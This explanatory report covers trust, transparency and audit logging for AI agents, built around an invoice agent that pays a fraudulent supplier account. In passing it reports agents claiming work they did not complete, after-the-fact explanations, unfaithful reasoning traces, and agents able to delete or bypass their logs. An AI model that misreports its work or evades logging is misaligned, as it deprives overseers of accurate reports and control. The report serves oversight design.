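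Later researchers extended the model. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) found that trust in an online shop, along with its usefulness and ease of use, helped predict whether people intended to buy from it. Venkatesh and Davis (2000) found that other people's expectations directly affected people's intention to use a system when their employer required it, but not when use was voluntary. A bookkeeper might therefore use the invoice agent because it saves a day's typing, because they trust it with the firm's money, or because the owner has told them to.

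It is hard to say how much trust affects adoption beyond the effects of usefulness and pressure from an employer. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers the most direct estimate. In one of its experiments, people's age, gender, education and general tendency to trust, together with the integrity of the AI system, explained between 30% and 55% of the variation in intentions to use it. Adding the trust score raised this to more than 70%. The increase is large, but some of it may be due to usefulness and employer pressure, which the analysis did not include. Trust and usefulness also overlap, because an agent doesn't save much work if users have to recheck every payment it makes.

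Workplace surveys suggest that people will use AI they don't trust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use was rising while trust was falling. According to Tech Brew (2025), the same survey found that the share of developers who used AI or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who distrusted its accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. If trust were the main driver of adoption, use should have dropped that year. In 2026 agent use grew further, but the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern with agents fell from 57% to 47%.

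Within a single survey, heavier users tend to be more trusting. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named a lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Trust may lead people to use AI more, or frequent use may build trust. But the daily users who named this barrier still used AI every day.

Employers seem to have a strong influence on adoption. Gallup describes managers' support as the strongest driver of widespread adoption. Employees whose managers actively back AI are almost twice as likely to use it frequently and seven times as likely to report that it helps them play to their strengths. *AI at Work, Quantified*, which describes an earlier Gallup survey of 23,700 employees, reports that people were most likely to use AI when it fitted the way they worked and their employer supported it. But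 supporting AI use is different from requiring it, and managers may be most supportive in jobs where AI is already useful.

None of these surveys compares trust, usefulness and employer pressure, so they can't show how much each one matters. I suspect that usefulness and employer pressure affect whether people use an agent more than trust does, and that trust has more effect on how much they let it do. The Stack Overflow figures fit this, since agent use nearly doubled but most users still wouldn't let an agent run by itself. A proper test would measure all three in the same employees and compare their answers with logs of their agent use over several months.

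### How wording changes the answer

The wording of a question can greatly change how much trust a survey finds. In *Talk to my AI agent*, Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries for Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on selling through AI agents. The headline result is that 74% would sooner trust a personal AI agent than their best friend to buy something for them. The survey also described specific ways of using an agent.

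| What the agent would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Carry out a specific instruction, such as renewing a subscription | 74% |
| Choose a product within set limits, with the consumer approving it before payment | 32% |
| Choose and buy within set limits, without approval | 9% |

The headline question compares an agent with a best friend, who may have poor taste or no interest in the product. Someone could prefer the agent and still not want either of them to spend their money. The questions in the table are about permission, so they come closer to measuring reliance, though they are still hypothetical. Support for buying without approval also varied with the type of purchase. It was 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and 7.0% for travel.

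The meaning of a result can change again when others repeat it. *Gen Z trust AI more than friends for buying advice* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the same 74% as the share who would trust AI more than their best friend "when deciding what to buy". Advice on what to buy is much less risky than a purchase, and the article does not mention that only 9% would let an agent buy without approval.

Questions about past behaviour avoid some of these problems but create others. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and found that 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the past six months, and that 10% had used agents to buy products. That 10% is close to the share of people in the other survey who said they were willing to let an agent buy something. The samples differ, but people may also disagree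 about what an agent is. EY's examples of autonomous AI include self-driving taxis and shopping carts that refill themselves, and some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary repeat order.

A firm that wants to know how far its bookkeeper trusts the invoice agent would do better to ask about a specific action, amount and safeguard, such as "Would you let it pay a known supplier up to €500 without asking you?" The bookkeeper can answer that question, and the firm can later compare the answer with the settings the bookkeeper chooses.

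## Does showing more make users' trust more accurate?

A firm may find that its bookkeeper approves too many wrong payments. A common remedy is to have the agent show more of its work. For this to help with Marsh Paper's changed bank account, five things have to happen:

1. **Shown:** The approval screen displays the new account number beside the stored one before the payment goes out.
2. **Noticed:** The bookkeeper sees that the numbers differ.
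3. **Understood:** The bookkeeper realises that only an email supports the change.
4. **Believed:** The bookkeeper takes this seriously and doesn't let a confident explanation from the agent outweigh it.
5. **Used:** The bookkeeper holds this payment and still approves the ordinary ones.

If each of the five links held four times out of five, independently, the bookkeeper would stop only about a third of such payments (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). So a display can do well on one link and still prevent few mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) accordingly proposes measuring understanding, error detection and trust separately.

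According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people need to recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adapt to it. Changing their average level of trust isn't enough. For example, a bookkeeper who becomes suspicious of an AI system and refuses every payment it proposes will catch all the errors, but their trust is no more accurate than before.

### The agent transparency model

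The best-known model of what an agent should show comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the information an operator needs about an agent.

| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | "Ready to pay Marsh Paper €4,180, account ending 7730" |
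| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "An email gives this account. The stored account ends 0412." |
| 3 | The expected outcome and any uncertainty | "Payment goes at four o'clock. Nobody has confirmed the account." |

Unlike Endsley's levels, these don't have to build on one another. A user short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

Chen and colleagues say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency. If the extra information reveals that an agent is unreliable, trust should fall. But *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reported that operators performed better with more transparent agents and also considered them more trustworthy. The higher trust is a good result only if the agents were reliable enough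 to justify it.

Reviews of the experiments disagree about how much transparency helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found that the results depended on the person's job. With more transparency, people who answered an agent's proposals tended to get better at accepting right ones and rejecting wrong ones, without extra workload. People who supervised an agent and could take over also tended to do better. For people who only monitored, the benefit was unclear. These results are more encouraging for approval requests than for live activity feeds. However, 12 of the experiments used students or other non-experts, and the review did not cover trust.

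Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The two reviews are compatible, because an average over different jobs can hide a benefit in one job. Van de Merwe and colleagues had to compare the direction of results instead, since the experiments reported their statistics too inconsistently to combine.

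### When people don't notice

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 12 of the 16 people who tested a spreadsheet agent worried about missing errors they would have caught by hand.

Where information appears may matter as much as how much is shown. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected, among other changes. Operators responded faster to problems, detected more deviations and found the work less complex. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant, and separate displays listed its past and current activities. Operators with those displays detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the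 plant and the agent, and that the extra displays drew their attention away. The agent in the third experiment also had a much bigger job, so display placement may not be the only cause.

People who use web agents also have to divide their attention. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants struggled to follow the web page and the agent's messages at the same time. One had not switched on previews of the agent's actions and missed that it had added four croissants to the cart. Another mistook a technical description of the page for the agent's reasoning, and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

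People can also overestimate how much they notice. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants skipped some of the screenshots supporting a single point, and several thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. A warning about Marsh Paper's account therefore belongs on the screen where the bookkeeper approves the payment, because the bookkeeper may never look at a separate activity panel.

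### When a wrong plan looks right

Letting people take part in the work might make them notice more. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now an old model, and worked in a simulation, so no real money was at risk.

Each person used one of four versions of the agent.

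| | Agent acts automatically | User reviews each action |
|---|---|---|
| User can't change the plan | 63 people | 64 people |
| User can edit the plan | 61 people | 60 people |

People allowed to edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. People who reviewed actions could approve each one, give feedback or choose a different action.

Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. People in a small pilot study had rated three of them as riskier: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The other three were setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's original plans were flawed for all three riskier tasks and correct for the other three, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

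The researchers asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. They counted trust in the plan as calibrated if the person trusted one that scored 5 out of 5 for quality or distrusted one that scored lower. For the execution, they compared people's trust with whether the result was correct. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the four groups.

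| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 0–13% |
| Credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 66–78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 36–52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 75–95% |
| Flights | Correct | 82–90% | 90–98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 3–23% |

Most people trusted the plan whether or not it was good. Calibrated trust averaged 50% or 51% in every group, which is about what someone would score by trusting all six original plans without reading them.

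Editing plans and reviewing actions did help people fix some mistakes. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it skipped one. Nobody who had to use the original plan got a correct result, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit it. On the Japan trip, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing each action raised the share of correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%.

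But people also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, 89% to 95% of results were correct with the original plan and 75% to 82% when people could edit it. Across all six tasks, 47% to 56% of results were correct, with no reliable difference between the groups. People who took part also reported more mental effort and less confidence, but they became no better at judging what to trust.

The currency task shows this most clearly. With the original plan, every result was wrong. The reported averages imply that 52% of people trusted the result when the agent acted automatically, and 56% did when they had reviewed each action. Every action on screen could look right because the mistake was a missing exchange. The two duplicate invoices are hard to spot for the same reason.

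He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote that they "look nice". People more inclined to trust automation in general gave the agent much higher trust ratings (a correlation of about 0.70) and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were right.

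The figures for trust in the plans probably understate how well people predicted results. The credit card plan scored only 3 out of 5, but the agent usually completed the task correctly, so many people whose trust counted as miscalibrated were right about the outcome. The trip plan, by contrast, was correct, but the result was usually wrong. The figures for trust in the execution avoid this problem, and they were 64% to 66% in every group, so they show no benefit from involvement either.

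Tasks with good plans also failed more often than users might expect. Of 717 tasks with a top-scoring plan, 235 (about a third) ended in a wrong result, and someone who reviewed only the plan would have had no warning.

### When explanations persuade

If people trust a plan because it looks reasonable, an explanation may make their trust less accurate. Researchers studied this before agents were common, using AI systems that only gave advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

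In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 people, some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a firm that chose its agent's interface by user satisfaction might pick one that does less to reduce overreliance. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs than others did.

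In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from checking. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If checking takes as much effort as the task, people may as well accept the answer.

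In five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. They helped less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

If the bookkeeper can process an invoice by hand in three minutes, nobody would spend 30 minutes reading a trace to check that one payment. Comparing two account numbers, however, takes five seconds. A quick check helps only if it can expose the error. A person can see whether a path leads out of a maze, but can't tell whether an email is genuine by reading "the supplier's email confirms the new account."

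*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the kinds of reasoning that chatbots now display. Five groups of 25 high school graduates received difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

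| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown a reasoning trace accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so the trace reduced underreliance but didn't help them catch errors. These results don't quite support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements,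 and a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers as correct, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and were right 66.7% of the time. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often (83.0%) and the raw trace least often (56.5%), even though another model had written the argument after the answer was produced. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with flawed reasoning, where higher trust and agreement were associated with detecting fewer errors.

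Bookkeepers are in a better position than these participants because they can call the supplier to check. The results still suggest that an agent should include the case against its own proposal, such as "only an email supports this change". The agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice, so it is a weak basis for approving a payment.

### When trust rises but error-catching doesn't

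Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) separate these two effects unusually well in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how much weight the adviser gave to factors such as fuel and travel time. For the other half, they also saw how it scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

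The next table covers the 64 people who received no information about the adviser's confidence. The last two rows apply their results to 100 missions, 25 of which the adviser gets wrong.

| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions per 100 missions | 82 | 86 or 87 |
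| Wrong advice accepted per 100 missions | 7 | 7 |

The extra information helped people make better decisions and reach correct ones faster. But almost all of the improvement came from accepting good advice more often. People still missed about as many of the adviser's mistakes as before, even though the fuller display contained clues to them, such as a missing weather symbol. For an invoice agent, this kind of information would keep the bookkeeper from rejecting good payments but might not stop the payment to Marsh Paper's unverified account.

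The other 67 people also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The labels were accurate, with highly confident advice right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice right 60% of the time. People rejected 74% of wrong advice when the adviser was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident, but they also accepted less of the right advice when its confidence was lower. People with the labels did no better than people without them, because the labels changed how willing they were to accept advice but not how well they could tell right advice from wrong.

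*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar result. Showing confidence for each decision didn't help, but explaining simple features of the algorithm in advance did. By contrast, participants in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment gave more correct medical answers when the system expressed uncertainty in words. Stated uncertainty may help most when it prompts someone to look for new evidence. The bookkeeper might hesitate after reading "60% confident", but after reading "nobody has confirmed this account, so ring the supplier" they would also know how to settle the doubt.

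Even people who notice and understand a problem may not act on it. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but was "just gonna trust it" anyway. Participants in Yan's approval experiment also allowed many actions that went beyond the task, although a request for each one appeared on the screen.

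### Three views of disclosure

Some researchers regard disclosure as a condition of oversight. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that people have to find a problem before they can take control and correct it. The user who never saw the croissants, for example, had no chance to remove them. The people with the fixed currency plan also needed a way to act, because they could not repair the plan even if they spotted the flaw. The view fits the better results among people who answer an agent's proposals, but it doesn't explain why so many people overlook errors that are in front of them.

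Others think disclosure gives users false reassurance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. It recommends making users check, for example by asking them "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who support disclosure, also warn that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability". This view explains why people trusted the tidy plans in He and colleagues' study, and it explains the effect of one-sided arguments. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that disclosure generally makes people worse at catching errors. In the experiments by Tatasciore and Palod, people accepted wrong advice about as often with fuller information or a reasoning trace as without it. The more common danger seems to be that people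 become more confident without catching more errors.

On the third view, a track record and enforced limits matter more than a detailed display. A bookkeeper who knows that the agent often mishandles changed bank details doesn't need to read the trace to know which invoices to check. If the payment software holds every payment to a changed account, the money is safe even when the bookkeeper isn't paying attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. This finding favours preventing bad actions over relying on people to spot them.

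A track record also has limits, because it can show the bookkeeper how often to expect an error but not which of this month's payments is wrong. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency led them to reject more of its mistakes.

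The evidence is strongest for combining enforced limits with a small amount of checkable information. Limits are more dependable for mistakes that somebody anticipated, because they work even if nobody notices the mistake. But after the software holds the payment to Marsh Paper, the bookkeeper still has to decide whether to release it, and needs the two account numbers, the email and a phone number the firm had for the supplier before the email arrived.

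## What must a record contain for others to audit an agent?

With the two account numbers, the email and an old phone number, the bookkeeper can decide today whether to release the payment to Marsh Paper, but other people may have questions much later. Suppose the agent did pay the new account, and three months later the real Marsh Paper calls to ask for its money. The firm's owner wants to know whether this was one mistake or one of many, and Marsh Paper wants to know when the firm paid and to which account. The bank's fraud team wants the original email, and a regulator might ask whether anyone was supervising the agent.

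None of these people saw the run, and they can't find out what happened by asking the agent. Its context from that afternoon is gone, and the developer may have replaced the model. A model that has to explain an old action writes a new explanation, as the Replit agent did. What an agent reported at the time is also poor evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a test of four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work in every trial but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of them. The firm's staff aren't neutral either, since a bookkeeper who approved the payment without reading it has a reason to make the record look better.

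These later readers need an audit log, a record that is protected against alteration and lets someone else reconstruct what the agent did. It has to include facts that the bookkeeper knew at the time and saw no need to write down. It doesn't have to be pleasant to read, because an auditor can search it with software.

### The fields of an audit log

The table lists the fields of an adequate log, with their values for entry 117 of the invoice run, where the agent changed Marsh Paper's bank details.

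| Field | Question it answers | Entry 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Who gave the agent this work, and in what words? | Bookkeeper, user 08, at 15:20: "Pay this month's supplier invoices" |
| Agent and versions | Which agent acted, and what was it running? | Invoice agent 3, model version 41, standing rules version 12 |
| Permissions | What could it do at that moment? | Read mailbox, edit supplier records, send payments |
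| Inputs | What information did it have? | The invoice, the stored account and the email from entry 116, with a link to a stored copy of each |
| Action | What did it ask the software to do, and when? | 15:52:07, change Marsh Paper's account from 0412 to 7730 |
| Result | What happened? | 15:52:08, accounting system confirmed the change |
| Approval | Who allowed it, and what did they see? | No request made; rules version 12 did not require one |
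| Errors and reversals | Did anything fail, and did anyone undo it? | No error; a later reversal gets its own entry that refers to 117 |

The approval field may be the most useful one here. Because no rule required approval, investigators have to focus on whoever set up the job. If there had been such a rule and the agent had found a way round it, they would focus on the agent instead. The permissions field helps for the same reason, since it shows whether the agent broke a limit or the firm never set one.

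When someone approves an action, the log should include what the approval screen displayed. A bookkeeper who saw only "Edit supplier record 2207" made a different decision from one who saw both account numbers. The log should also show what happened after a refusal. Jarmak distinguishes a review that can stop an action from one that records a rejection but still allows the action to go ahead.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that most logging systems concentrate on technical events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the AI system, such as unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the invoice run, for example, a purely technical log would show a successful edit and a successful payment,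 and the problem would appear only in the fields for delegation and approval.

A record needs version numbers because an agent can change between a mistake and the audit. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a firm must document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects, since evidence about the old configuration may not apply to the new one. If the firm rewrote its standing rules in September, an auditor can't use August's runs to judge how the agent handles changed accounts in November.

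The log must also cover the runs in which nothing went wrong. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely include how much the system was used, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them. Three bad payments would be a reason to stop using an agent that had made 40 payments in total, but if it had made 4,000, its error rate might be lower than a bookkeeper's.

A log covering many months can also expose mistakes that are hard to see in a single run. The two duplicate invoices looked ordinary in every record of this month's work. An auditor can search a year of entries for any invoice number the firm paid twice, or for every payment to an account that the agent had changed the same day.

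### Protecting the log from alteration

An entry is only as reliable as the process that wrote and stored it. That process has four steps.

**The software around the model writes the log entries.** When the model asks to edit a supplier record, its request passes through ordinary software before reaching the accounting system. That software can write one entry before it forwards the request and another when the reply arrives. Jarmak recommends recording the intention and an identifier for the operation before any action with outside effects. If the connection drops during a payment, before the reply arrives, the log contains a request with no result, and the firm knows to ask the bank. The model can add a comment, but the log should label it as the model's text.

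**The agent has no access to the stored log.** An agent that can delete files could otherwise delete the log, on purpose or by accident. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (a login that belongs to a program). Jarmak describes an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data.

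**The storage is append-only.** Software can add entries but can't edit or delete them. If the bookkeeper restores the old account number, the change becomes a new entry and entry 117 stays as it was. Software should generate the bookkeeper's summaries from the log and save them as separate files. Jarmak recommends a similar arrangement for an agent's memory, because once someone overwrites the original record, nobody can recover what the rewrite left out.

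**Each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.** Even a small change to the text produces a different hash. Append-only storage stops ordinary edits, but an administrator may be able to get around it. Linking entries this way, called hash chaining, makes such an edit detectable.

A toy version of this calculates each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the number in the entry and keeping the last three digits. Suppose entry 116 has the fingerprint 250, and somebody later replaces 7730 with 0412 in entry 117 to hide the change of account.

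| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 117: set account to 7730 | 3 × 250 + 7730 = 8480, so **480** | 3 × 250 + 0412 = 1162, so **162** |
| 118: record invoice for €4,180 | 3 × 480 + 4180 = 5620, so **620** | 3 × 162 + 4180 = 4666, so **666** |
| 119: pay €4,180 | 3 × 620 + 4180 = 6040, so **040** | 3 × 666 + 4180 = 6178, so **178** |

An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 117 gets 162, but the stored fingerprint is 480, so somebody has altered the entry. If the culprit also changes the stored fingerprint to 162, entry 118 no longer matches. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

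Someone with full control of the log could do that, so the firm needs to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere that person can't reach, for example by emailing it to its outside accountant every evening. The accountant's copy is 040, but the rewritten log ends in 178. This mismatch shows that the log was changed, and the accountant doesn't need to see any invoices to detect it.

The toy formula would be useless in practice because many different entries have the same fingerprint. Changing 7730 to 0730, for example, still gives 480. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints and is designed to make such matches infeasible to find.

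### What an intact log can't prove

A matching chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the accountant received the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true or complete. If the agent could also reach the bank through a browser that the logging software didn't cover, payments made that way would be missing from an intact log. The usual remedy is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps, such as the bank statement. A payment on the statement with no matching log entry means that something bypassed the log.

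The log also can't show whether the inputs were genuine. It would preserve the email about Marsh Paper's new account exactly as it arrived, whoever sent it. It can't show that a person who clicked "approve" had read the request or, if three colleagues share a password, that the person at the keyboard was user 08.

Above all, an auditor can't establish from the log why the agent chose an action. The log can include the reasoning trace, but even an unaltered trace may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and Pan and colleagues warn that even a correct answer can come with a misleading trace. An auditor can establish that the email was in the model's context at entry 116 and that the edit followed at entry 117, but can only infer that the email caused the edit. That inference is fairly safe here because, although the new account number also appeared on the invoice, the agent made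 the change only after searching for confirmation. In less obvious cases, the auditor would have to rerun the task without the email, which requires the stored inputs and the old model version.

For many audits, the cause inside the model matters less than who gave the agent the power to change bank details and whether anyone was supposed to check. The firm has to show both, and it can use the log to do so.

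### Identifying agents to outsiders

A firm's log helps people who know which firm to ask. Marsh Paper's bank, or a website that an agent visits, may not know that an agent was involved. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures to address this. Agent identifiers would let other parties see that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring would flag or block problematic behaviour, and activity logs would keep a record for later investigation. Much of the later discussion of agent identifiers builds on that paper.

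An identifier has to be quite specific to help an investigator. The model's name alone would leave perhaps thousands of firms to check. A bank investigating a payment needs to know which firm's agent sent it, for whom, and whom to contact. The identifier also shouldn't be text that the agent can type into a message, because a fraudster's agent could type the same text. A cryptographic signature from the firm would be much harder to copy.

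Chan and colleagues also discuss the drawbacks. People can run agents on their own computers, where no central company can insist on logs, so the companies that supply computing power or tools might have to do some of the logging. Those companies would learn a lot about what everyone's agents do, which raises concerns about privacy and the concentration of power.

### Tracing conventions and published information

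Developers already collect much of the technical data for an audit log when they trace software to find bugs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for this data. Its conventions for generative AI divide a run into timed steps, called spans, and link each one to the step that started it. They also set standard field names for the agent, the model, the tool called and the amount of text processed, so a firm can combine records from different developers' agents without translating each one.

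Debugging traces are still not enough for an audit. Developers often keep only a sample of them to save money, so they may not have the run that went wrong, which is the one an auditor needs. The 2025 conventions also omit the text of prompts and results by default, because it may be sensitive, and include little about who delegated a task or approved an action. A firm that relies on these conventions has to add those fields itself.

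Standards bodies have started to address some of these gaps. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, had a draft standard on logging for AI systems in 2025. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for agents, with early work on identifying them and authorising their actions. Europe is drafting its own standard in connection with the AI Act.

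Buyers can't learn much in advance about the records they will get. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about third-party testing. For many business agents, public documents didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor the trace of an individual run. A firm that needs an audit log should ask for a sample before it buys, since the feature may exist even if it isn't documented.

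### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on these records. Its logging and oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems and apply to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including sorting CVs, managing workers, scoring exams and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the rules for high-risk systems probably don't cover the invoice agent. The same firm would be a deployer of a high-risk system if it used an agent to shortlist job applicants.

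artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* would require the provider of the recruitment agent to build in automatic logging that works throughout the system's lifetime. The logs must capture events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, so the provider has to work that out from the system's purpose and risks.

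Under Article 13, the provider must also make the system transparent enough for deployers, the firms that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must give them instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", as quoted in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to RGPD's *Automatically generated logs*.

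Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people saw a warning about unnecessary data requests and still granted many of them.

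The firm that uses the recruitment agent has its own duties under Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. It must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and report if it may pose a risk that the Act covers;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
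- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace;
- tell applicants that it is using the system in decisions about them.

Six months is short for some purposes. An applicant might not suspect discrimination until a year later, and the fraud at Marsh Paper took three months to surface. The law requires a period that suits the system's purpose, with six months as the minimum. The deployer also only has to keep logs "under its control". If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may hold very few logs unless its contract gives it access.

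### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these five articles applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them when it took effect on 27 July.

| High-risk system | Duties now start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
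| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment left the wording of the five articles unchanged, but it lets the Commission limit some of the duties in them for products whose own safety law gives at least equal protection. It also lists agentic AI as an emerging technology among the codes for organisations that assess high-risk systems, but this doesn't create separate logging duties for agents.

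If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. The exemption for older systems seems awkward for agents, because developers keep replacing the model, the tools and the instructions. If a developer replaces only the model in a recruitment agent, whether that counts as a significant design change could decide whether anyone has to keep logs.

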